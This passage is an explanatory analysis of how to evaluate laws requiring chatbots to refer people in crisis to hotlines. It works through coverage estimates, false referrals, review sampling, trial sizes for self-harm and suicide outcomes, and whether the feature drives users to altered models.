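Suppose there are 100,000 such conversations a year. If 80% take place on covered chatbots, 95% of those are on versions with the feature, and the feature recognizes 70% of those, coverage is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 53%. About 53,000 conversations would lead to a referral. Improving recognition to 90% would raise coverage to 68%, while extending the law to every chatbot would instead raise it to 67%. A regulator could then compare the cost of the two improvements.

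No one could work out this coverage from the number of referrals that companies report. If the covered chatbots also had 50 million ordinary conversations and wrongly gave a referral in one of every thousand, the companies would report 50,000 more referrals. Nearly half of the total of about 103,000 would then have gone to people who showed no sign of a crisis.

Independent reviewers would have to read a sample of conversations, under strict privacy rules, to find the crises that a chatbot missed. In this example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about 16 with signs of a crisis. Reviewers could find more by concentrating on conversations that a separate screening tool had flagged, while still reading some that it had not. They would also need surveys of people who had been in crisis, because company records would not cover altered models or chatbots outside the law.

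To measure whether people who get a referral seek help, a crisis line could give each chatbot company its own number or link and count the contacts without learning who the users were. Like red-cell folate, these contacts could serve as an early sign of benefit once research had shown that they reduce self-harm.

A trial could test that without denying anyone a referral. The company could randomly assign users to see either a hotline number or an offer to connect them immediately, and researchers could compare later hospital treatment for self-harm among users who had agreed to link their records. If 500 in every 100,000 users needed such treatment each year, detecting a 10% reduction would take about 300,000 users in each group. Detecting the same percentage reduction in suicides, at a yearly rate of 10 in 100,000, would take about 15 million users in each group.

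Comparing states would be cheaper but less reliable. New York and California now require referrals and many other states do not, but a company may use the same system everywhere, as Anthropic does with its watermark. Users in states without a law would then get referrals too, so a small difference in outcomes between states would not show that referrals had failed.

Researchers should also check whether the feature causes harm. Some users might stop confiding in a chatbot that interrupts them with a hotline number, or switch to an altered model that never does. Surveys could show how many people in crisis have switched. If many have, fewer people may be getting help even if the referral rate on the covered chatbots has risen.
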